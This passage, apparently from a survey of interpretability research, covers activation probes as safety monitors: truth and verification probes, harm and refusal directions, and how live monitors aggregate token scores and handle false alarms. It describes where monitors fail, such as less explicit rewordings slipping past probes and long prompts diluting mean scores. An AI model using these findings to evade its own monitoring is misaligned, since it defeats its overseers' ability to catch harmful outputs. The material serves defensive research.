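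Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the model to deceive when labelling factual statements true or false, and the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction from one layer changed the model's answer for only 18% of statements, so the model used something along that direction for some of its answers.

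They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained for this purpose, to split the activations into thousands of features. The features most closely aligned with the probe were mostly not the ones the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only on alignment changed 6%, although it moved the probe's score about five times as much as the first removal did. Removing 16 random features changed 1%. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which features the model uses.

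Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, found a signal that probes could read but that was no help in steering the model. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle that requires searching and backtracking. By the end of the model's reasoning, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. They then steered the model's attention heads along several kinds of correctness direction. On 256 problems, the best results fixed five answers and broke three or four. Steering all 22 heads with the probes' own directions fixed three and broke seven.

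This doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal. Nwadike and colleagues tested whether steering improves answers. The model may rely on a signal that its search is on the wrong track, but that signal need not contain a better move, so changing it might not improve the answer.

A null result also means little if the behaviour has no room to change. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could read the truth perfectly, but small amounts of steering had no consistent effect on how often the model told a rival the truth. In one test, the rate was zero before steering, so the test could only have detected an increase.

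### A check in a model that plays Countdown

The Countdown study by Lee and colleagues is the clearest case of researchers both reading a check and switching it off. In Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, one way to reach 28 from 20, 14 and 40 is 40 × 14 / 20. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers in the required format. Training made the model's reasoning so uniform that it marked every attempt with either "(this works)" or "(not 28)", where the number was the puzzle's target. The researchers therefore knew where to look for the verdict.

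They trained linear probes on activations from just before the verdict, using 327,680 examples. Accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. The labels were the words "this" and "not", so the probes predicted the model's verdict on its attempt, like the layer-30 probe on Gemma in the previous section. They also converted activations from late layers directly into tokens, a technique called the logit lens. After correct attempts, the top tokens included "SUCCESS" and "bingo". After failed attempts, they were often Chinese words with meanings such as "does not conform".

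#### Switching off the feed-forward vectors

The output of each feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Lee and colleagues selected the 50 vectors in each layer that were most similar to the probe's "success" direction. Many of them promoted tokens such as "yes" and "correctly", so they seemed likely to be part of the check. When the researchers set these vectors' weights to zero, the probability of "this" after a correct attempt fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives several figures). But "this" was still the most probable token, so the output didn't change.

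In longer tests, switching off both the "success" and "failure" vectors disrupted verification more than switching off the "success" vectors alone. The failure vectors should be inactive after a correct attempt, but inactive components in this model have small negative weights instead of zero. A negative weight reverses a vector, so the inactive failure vectors push slightly towards success.

#### Switching off the attention heads

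The 33 heads mentioned earlier each gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number when the model had reached it. The main test used 300 problems that the model had solved and verified. The researchers disabled the heads whenever the model was about to state whether its solution was correct. The model then almost always labelled its correct solution wrong and kept searching.

To find a smaller set of heads, they scored each head by how strongly its output would activate the success vectors, then switched heads off one at a time. Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough. Without them, most of the success vectors' activations fell sharply, often to around zero or below. The heads therefore seem to bring in the result of a comparison with the target, and the feed-forward vectors strengthen it.

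*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that an effect from disabling a head doesn't show that the head has a specific role, because the effect might come from general disruption. Lee and colleagues included random sets of three and 33 heads as baselines, and the drop in the success vectors also suggests a specific effect. It is less clear which part of the check the three heads perform. They might only retrieve the target, in which case disabling them would stop verification even if the comparison happened elsewhere, because the model would have no target to compare against.

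#### A general reasoning model

The researchers repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, with five worked examples in the prompt so that it would use the same format. They transferred the old probe using a linear map fitted between the two models' token embeddings, rather than training a new one. The feed-forward vectors they found with the transferred probe again promoted words such as "success" and "cannot".

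The heads were much harder to narrow down. A lower threshold of 5% attention selected 552 of the 1,920 heads, and the smaller set that disrupted verification still contained 351. After marking a correct solution as wrong, the model also usually corrected itself, writing something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." This suggests that other parts of the model can also perform the check. Because the intervention disabled almost a fifth of the model's heads, the evidence for a specific mechanism is much weaker here than in the small model.

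Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found a full circuit, meaning all the components that carry out the check and the connections between them. Even in the small model, other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets of 8 to 17 heads that also stopped verification when turned off. Their scoring method ignores interactions between heads and any processing between the heads and the feed-forward vectors. Countdown is also unusual because the prompt states the target. A model checking a trivia answer must rely on what it learned in training, and the researchers only speculate that the mechanism is similar.

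### When the right answer arrives too late

Comparing two numbers is a good check in Countdown, but elsewhere it can miss obvious errors. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters could spot errors in written solutions to simple word problems. A model was counted as correct only if it rejected the flawed solution and accepted the matching solution without errors. If Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, for example, a flawed solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 and then conclude that she has 13. With a single wrong number like this, the models' average accuracy ranged from 59% to 99%. When the solution repeated the error and concluded that Jane has 16 apples, accuracy was only 3% to 41%.

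All four models gave the right sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves. To judge a solution, however, they relied heavily on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which attend strongly from one number to the other when their digits match. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers took the attention patterns of six such heads from a solution with a single wrong number, amplified them, and patched them into a run with a repeated error. The model then detected many more of the repeated errors.

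The order of the layers may explain why the models didn't use the correct sum. The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B a linear probe could read the correct sum only in the higher ones. To test this, the researchers took the activation at the written sum in layer 22 and added it at layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points from 12%, with little loss on single errors. Two of the other models also improved a lot, while Llama 3.2 3B improved less. An activation contains much more than a sum, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests the model can use the information if it arrives early enough.

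A probe on the higher layers could therefore help catch an error that the model approves. But its success would only show that the model had computed the right sum, not that it had compared the sum with the written solution. The tests used single-digit additions in solutions written by the researchers, and larger models or models checking their own work may behave differently.

### Doubt at the point of an error

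A model can also state its doubts in its output, where they can influence its later steps. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tests whether a model states doubt when it makes a mistake, and whether doubt helps it recover.

Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After every step, the models had to state their confidence in that step and in all the steps so far. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to locate the first wrong step. In a validation test, Claude found the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions. The final data contained 2,017 attempts with errors.

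The models' stated confidence hardly changed when they made errors. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in that step was between 95.3% and 99.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, confidence in the solution so far dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7% of errors and 4.1% of comparable correct steps. For the other models, it dropped that much at no more than 1.6% of errors. Among steps at the same position, stated confidence distinguished sound steps from those at or after the first error with an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.561.

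In the second part, Theron cut off solutions right after the wrong step, replaced both confidence ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The 10% rating raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. In another version, the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work whenever its rating for the solution so far was below 50%. The table shows the results for that version, including those for the same ratings after a correct step.

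| Model | Right answer after a wrong step (95% → 10% rating) | Right answer after a correct step (95% → 10% rating) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 20.5% |

Break-even precision is the share of a monitor's alarms that must be real errors for the intervention to help on balance:

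break-even precision = harm / (gain + harm)

Doubt gained Llama 15.9 points after a wrong step and lost it 22.8 points after a correct one, so doubt helps on average only when the chance that the step is wrong exceeds 22.8 / 38.7, or about 59%. Phi-4's figure is less certain, because it is based on only 25 problems and the loss after correct steps was not statistically significant. False alarms do more harm when a monitor checks repeatedly. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the error is in the sixth step, it has only a 77% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm.

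The models respond to doubt but rarely express it at the right moment. Theron didn't examine activations or token probabilities, so it can't show whether the models failed to detect their errors or detected them without lowering the stated number. The early-stopping experiments in the previous section suggest that a probe could sometimes provide the missing warning, but those experiments used reasoning models, which Theron didn't test.

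### What a monitor can conclude

The signal that controls a model's behaviour may differ from the one that best tracks whether its answers are right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They built a confidence direction for Gemma 3 27B from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, all of them correct, so that the direction would not just separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding this direction to the activations made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Across four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for confidence based on token probabilities, although it was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs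 Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a similar result in Gemma 4 31B, where steering the part of stated confidence unrelated to token probabilities changed how often the model abstained. A monitor meant to predict abstention may therefore need a different probe from one meant to catch errors.

Removal and insertion work best together. Removal can miss a signal that has a backup elsewhere, as with the line break after Gemma's answers. Insertion can make a model use information that it normally lacks at that point, as in the arithmetic experiment. Dependence is also a matter of degree, and "readable" always means readable by a particular kind of probe at a particular layer and token. With those limits, there are four possible cases:

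| Case | What a monitor may conclude | Intervention that identifies the case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, and behaviour depends on it | The score tracks something that affects the output, at least on inputs like those tested | Removing or inserting the signal changes behaviour much more than the same change in a random direction | The verdict in the Countdown model |
| Readable, but behaviour doesn't depend on it | The score may still predict errors, but the model may not act on them | Neither removal nor insertion changes behaviour, even though it had room to change | The copy of Gemma's verdict just after the line break |
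| Not readable, but behaviour depends on it | A low score is no reassurance, and the monitor needs a different probe, layer or token | Swapping whole activations between runs that differ only in the relevant property changes behaviour, though the probe cannot tell the runs apart | A signal that an upgrade has moved away from an old probe's direction |
| Not readable, and behaviour doesn't depend on it | There is no evidence of a check at this point, though one may exist elsewhere | The same swap has no effect | The correct sum at the stage where small models validate a solution |

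## Safety judgments: recognising harm and deciding to refuse

When a model judges whether a request is safe, the result is usually visible because the model either refuses or answers, so researchers can compare a probe's reading with the model's behaviour on each request. These comparisons suggest that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are partly separate, and that a monitor can detect harmful requests well while adding little to the model's own refusals.

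### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one, they found a direction in the residual stream that largely controlled refusal. The direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, measured at the template tokens just after the request. These fixed tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's, and their activations can carry information about the request. The researchers computed a candidate direction for each layer and template token, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on other prompts. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests.

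The models normally refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the direction given by the difference between the two averages could represent harm, refusal or both.

As mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by harmfulness at the request's last token and by refusal at the prompt's last token. They found this by looking at requests the model had handled wrongly. Activations for harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to those for refused harmful requests at the request's last token, but closer to those for answered harmless requests at the prompt's last token. Harmless requests that the model had refused showed the opposite pattern.

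The difference of means at the request's last token gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference of means at the prompt's last token gives a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence because, as Zhao and colleagues explained in reply to a reader, the refusal direction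 mostly promotes words that express refusal, including "No". The model might therefore have kept answering "No" even if its judgment of the request had changed.

They also found that harmfulness directions varied with the type of harm, while refusal directions were more consistent. A harm probe that works on requests about weapons, for example, may need separate testing on fraud.

### From a direction to a score

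The projection of an activation h onto a direction v is h·v, but its size means little without something to compare it with. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, expressed it relative to ordinary harmless prompts:

z = (h·v − m) / σ

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of h·v over the harmless prompts. If those prompts average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a request with a projection of 3.5 scores +3. Karne built both directions for Google's Gemma 4 31B and used them to score 10,000 prompts from real conversations. Only 1% of the prompts scored above +2.11 for harm or +3.44 for refusal, so these values can serve as thresholds.

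Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard, which works slightly differently. At the request's last token, it compares the activation with the average harmful and the average harmless activation:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

Latent Guard flags a request if the score is zero or higher. If the cosines were 0.7 and 0.6 at every layer, the score would be 0.1, so it would flag the request.

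### When a model recognises harm but answers anyway

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 8.3% of one set of harmful requests, while a layer-skipping version called FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 41.7%. One possible explanation was that skipping layers had stopped the model from recognising harm.

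Li and Harris trained a linear probe at each layer on the last token of the prompt. At layer 16 of 32, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful requests, the layer 20 probe scored the request as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

The researchers then changed a single decision to run or skip a later layer while the model processed the prompt. In six cases, skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In another case, running a layer that the model had skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal. For example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it ran layer 21, but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. The layer-16 probe must have given the same score both times, because the two runs were identical up to that point. Such reversals were rare, and another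 170 refusals remained refusals after the same kind of change.

The signal at layer 16 seems to influence refusal. In one example, Li and Harris took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced the activation at its last token with that of a matching harmful request. The model first said it couldn't provide tutorials, but then explained how to repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same size did not have this effect.

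A monitor of this check therefore needs separate readings for recognising harm and deciding to refuse. A high harm score with a low refusal score suggests that the model is about to answer a request it has recognised as harmful. A low harm score with a high refusal score suggests a needless refusal. If both scores are low, the request may be harmless or the model may have failed to recognise the harm, and the scores cannot distinguish these cases. *HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that couples the harm and refusal directions to make models safer. If it works as intended, the two readings should disagree less often.

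### Monitors miss many of the requests that models answer

Flagging a request that the model would have refused anyway prevents little harm. Karne therefore measured how well monitors detect the harmful requests that a model would answer. The study used 647 requests from three public collections and wrote each request in three versions, which differed in how explicitly they stated the same aim. Gemma 4 31B replied to each version eight times, and Karne counted a version as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 12 of the most explicit versions, 71 of the intermediate ones and 340 of the least explicit.

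Four of the seven monitors were text guards, which are separate models that classify requests from their text. The other three read Gemma's activations: a linear probe at the request's last token, an attention probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and a reimplementation of Latent Guard. Karne set every threshold to flag 1% of the ordinary prompts. These are the results for the least explicit versions:

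| Monitor | AUROC | Flagged among refused requests | Flagged among answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. The linear probe had a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard but caught fewer than half as many of the answered requests. AUROC doesn't reflect this weakness because it covers all thresholds and includes the refused requests.

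Gemma's activations help explain the gap. Among the least explicit versions, the harm score averaged +3.1 for refused requests and +1.2 for answered ones, with the threshold at +2.1. The refusal score averaged +6.3 for refused requests and +2.5 for answered ones, with the threshold at +3.4. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused in their bluntest version but answered in a less explicit one, the harm score fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between the two. The sign of harm had itself weakened, so in most of these cases Gemma does not seem to have recognised the harm and then answered anyway. Only 24% of the answered requests had a harm score above the threshold, so a monitor with two readings would also have missed most of them.

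Two automated graders compared Gemma's answers with the original requests, and for 86% of the 344 requests, both rated at least one answer harmful. Two human reviewers rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful. This is evidence against the view that the less explicit requests were mild enough for Gemma to answer. Differences in severity could still explain part of the gap in the table, because the refused and answered groups contain different requests. They are less likely to be the main explanation, because Karne found a similar gap within each of eight categories of harm when pooling the text guards.

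Lowering the threshold helps only somewhat. A threshold on Gemma's harm score that flags 10% of ordinary prompts still misses half of the answered requests and 14% of the refused ones. Combining monitors helps little because they tend to miss the same requests. At a shared false-positive rate of 1%, all seven together missed 184 of the 344 requests, while the best single monitor missed 153.

Training on varied wording was more effective. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness. On new examples, this raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24% to 89%. But the fine-tuned model also flagged 9% of harmless requests containing alarming words, up from 0.4%. Karne did not try this training on the monitors that read activations.

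### Using refusal as the baseline

A refusal can be scored like a monitor's alarm: it is a hit if the request is harmful and a false alarm if the request is harmless. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) uses this scoring to compare monitors with refusals in 15 open models. The test set contained 2,248 requests, worded to make harmful ones look safer or harmless ones look more suspicious. The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

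For each model, the researchers set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused. If a model refused 24 of the 536 harmless requests, for example, its monitor was set to give 24 false alarms. They then compared how many harmful requests the model refused with how many the monitor flagged.

Latent Guard caught 23% at the request's last token. It did worse than refusal in 13 models and better in none. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class caught 32%, about the same as refusal and as a classifier that used only text embeddings. Llama Guard 3, which is independent of the monitored model, caught 40%.

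Latent Guard caught 44% at the prompt's last token. It beat refusal in 12 of the 15 models, with a median gain of seven percentage points across all 15. But Zhao and colleagues had found the refusal signal at that same token, so the monitor might only be detecting the model's decision whether to refuse.

#### Judgment or decision?

Mishra and colleagues tested this using requests on which two models, A and B, disagreed. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score separates the requests that A refused from those it answered, and π_BA the same for B. Their statistic is

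Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose the two monitors gave each request the same score, based only on its harmfulness. Because A refused exactly the requests that B answered, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, and Π would be 0. If each monitor's scores instead tracked its own model's decisions, both AUROCs could be high and Π would be positive.

On the reworded requests, Latent Guard's Π was 0.05 at the request's last token and 0.42 at the prompt's last token. The probability that the model would begin its reply with a typical refusal word had a Π of 0.49. The researchers tried 38 combinations of method, training data and position. The combinations with a Π of at least 0.25 all beat refusal, by 4 to 10 points, while those at 0.18 or below gained at most about 3 points. So the monitors that beat refusal were largely detecting the model's decision to refuse.

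One harmless request, for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay, shows the difference. Llama 3 8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the request's last token. Gemma 3 12B refused it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the prompt's last token, reproducing the model's mistake.

The layer matters as well as the token. At the prompt's last token, the first 40% of layers were about as independent of the decision to refuse as the request's last token was. The link to the decision began to strengthen 40–50% of the way through the network. Li and Harris's layer-16 probe read the prompt's last token halfway through the model, which may be why it could detect harm in requests that the model answered.

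#### How much of the gain is real

Part of the seven-point gain arises because the study identified refusals by searching replies for standard phrases. In an audit of 135 replies that this method had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised help, or refused in different words. When a monitor flags one of these requests, the study counts this as a catch, even though the model did little harm. But Latent Guard does catch some real failures. The researchers read the openings of 12 flagged replies that had been counted as answers, and three or four complied outright.

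Latent Guard looks much worse in these results than in the original ones. Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard was right 75% of the time on one type of adversarial prompt for Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The choice of threshold seems to explain much of the difference. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary harmless requests, their monitors also flagged many harmful requests that models had answered. But Latent Guard then flagged 30% of the reworded harmless requests, while models refused 4.5% of them.

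### When an upgrade weakens refusal

A harm monitor is more useful if an upgrade has weakened the model's refusals. In Karne's study, the linear probe flagged 94% of the 647 bluntest requests, but this added almost nothing because Gemma refused 635 of them anyway. If an upgrade made Gemma answer all 647 and the probe kept working, it would flag 94% of the harmful requests Gemma answered.

The differences between models in the study by Mishra and colleagues support the same conclusion. Llama 3 8B refused 64% of the harmful requests, and Latent Guard, applied at the request's last token, caught 30 percentage points fewer. OLMoE refused only 14%, and Latent Guard did about as well as refusal. But these are different models, not versions of one model before and after an upgrade.

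The best evidence that a harm probe keeps working comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). The study applied frozen probes to 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. At the request's last token, the AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every model, and accuracy at the original threshold was at least 97.7%. This held even for a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning moved the activations but preserved the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the probe's direction. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal.

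In the models with weakened refusal, the separation at the template's last token shrank to a median of 38% of its original size, so a probe that reads the decision to refuse is less likely to keep working. After an upgrade, a monitor that tracks both harm and refusal could detect a harm score that stays high while the refusal score falls.

The near-perfect AUROCs suggest that these harmful requests were easy to recognise. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, every activation monitor scored at least 0.998 on requests similar to its training data, and even a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.96 to 0.98. A probe that still works after fine-tuning will probably still miss requests whose harm was barely detectable from the original model's activations. Another advantage of a text guard is that upgrading the monitored model cannot change the guard's verdicts, though the guard takes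 more compute to run than a probe.

A more direct test would take the harmful requests that a model refused before an upgrade but answers afterwards, and count how many the old probe flags at a realistic false-positive rate. Neither Karne nor Mishra and colleagues ran this test, because they did not fine-tune the models they monitored.

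## Running probes while a model is working

A live monitor scores activations as the model produces them, so the company running the model can act before the user sees the whole reply. Probes suit this job because they add almost no delay. The harder parts are turning thousands of token scores into one decision and keeping false alarms down when real cases are rare.

### From an activation to an alarm

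Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a chemical procedure and the model starts to reply. At every token, the software running the model copies the activation at the chosen layer and computes the probe's score, w·h + b. It then updates a combined score for the exchange and compares it with a threshold. If the combined score is above the threshold, the system can log the exchange for later review, pass it to a more accurate monitor, or stop the reply. Otherwise, the reply continues.

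The right threshold for a probe depends on what happens when it raises an alarm, because stopping a harmless reply annoys a user, while an unnecessary second check only uses extra computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They considered the probe too weak to trigger actions that directly affect users, but potentially useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely.

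*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It estimates how much computation a probe on every layer adds on top of what the model already does. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

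The operator needs access to the model's weights, or at least to the machines that run it. People who use a commercial model over the internet get text but not activations. In practice, only companies that run their own models and people who run open-weight models can use probes.

### Combining the token scores

The simplest ways to combine token scores are to take their mean or their maximum. A third is an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average:

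average at token t = α × (score at token t) + (1 − α) × (average at token t − 1)

Here are all three for an invented reply of eight tokens, with α = 0.5 and an average that starts at 0:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | −3 | −2 | 5 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean so far | −3.0 | −2.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Maximum so far | −3 | −2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
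| Moving average | −1.5 | −1.8 | 1.6 | −0.7 | −1.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the maximum raises an alarm at the third token, whose high score may be a stray spike. The moving average raises one at the eighth token, during the sustained run of high scores at the end, and the mean never raises one.

An attention probe computes two numbers for each token, a learned importance s and a value v, and its score is

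Σ exp(s)·v / Σ exp(s)

During a reply, the system only needs to keep the two sums and add one term to each at every new token. The learned weights can still favor the wrong tokens. In one prompt that McKenzie and colleagues examined, "jammer" had a high value, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

The choice between taking the mean of the token scores and taking the maximum matters more for longer prompts. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +5 and all other tokens score −1. The mean is 3.0 in a prompt of 150 tokens, but −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the maximum makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of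 setting off an alarm.

Google ran into both problems with Gemini, whose users can submit prompts of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on shorter prompts and then tested them on long ones, which they made by surrounding requests with code repositories. The table shows some of the results:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged |
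|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 0.3% |

MultiMax scores each token along several learned directions, takes the highest score for each direction and adds them up. Rolling attention takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a short harmful passage can stand out in a long prompt but a single stray token has less influence. The last row is a language model instructed to classify the prompt, which costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as a probe.

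An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks and flagging 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training it was 22 times as expensive. A better way of combining scores worked nearly as well without the added expense.

The best method for detecting cyberattack requests may not be the best for other properties. When McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect high-stakes conversations, attention, a score-weighted average and the plain mean worked best, while the maximum and the highest rolling mean generally did worse. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, whereas one sentence can make a request for a cyberattack harmful.

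#### Training for a reply in progress

The Gemini probes in this study read only the user's input, so they can block a request but can't detect a reply that becomes harmful halfway through. Anthropic's probe also reads the reply as the model writes it. This complicates training, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph.

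Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting the errors. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave each position a weight proportional to exp(average score). In a harmful exchange with one position at −3 and another at +3, the first gets about 0.2% of the weight and the second gets the rest. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the highest scores, which are most likely to cause a false alarm. In live use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

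The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break the defences, with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Weighting and averaging each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it most. A probe on all layers let about 1.4% of attacks through, and probes on fewer layers let more through. The all-layer probe nearly matched a separate monitor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

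### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor detects 90% of bad exchanges with a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90 bad exchanges but also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 alarms are real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

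Even a very high AUROC can't rule this out, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common the bad cases are. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. None of the monitors in the table has a rate close to that on short harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flags 0.3% of them.

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds to minimise a weighted error, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Raising the weight on missed attacks from its initial value of 1 to 5 cut the share of short attacks that the rolling-attention probe missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, but increased the share of short harmless prompts it flagged from 0.2% to 0.7%. A threshold also needs checking after every upgrade, since the probe's scores can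 shift even if it still ranks cases well.

### Passing suspicious cases to a larger model

A second monitor can remove many of the false alarms. In the example, the probe would pass its 10,089 alarms to a larger model. If that model also detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. This assumes that the two monitors make independent errors, which is optimistic because a harmless exchange that triggers the probe will often trigger the larger model too. The second monitor also can't catch the ten bad exchanges that the probe missed.

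McKenzie and colleagues used a language model to check the cases about which the probe was least certain. They ranked all the cases by probe score, passed a chosen percentage closest to the median to the language model, and averaged the two scores for those cases. Some language models improved the combined result even though they did worse than the probe when used alone. Using a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B monitor on 40% of cases worked as well as using it on all of them. But uncertain cases were likely to be near the median because half the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes. In the service with 100 bad exchanges per million, nearly all the cases around the median would be obviously harmless, so the language model would need to check cases with much higher scores instead.

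Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one, and sends only the prompts in between to a Gemini model. One such combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash and rose when more did. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy.

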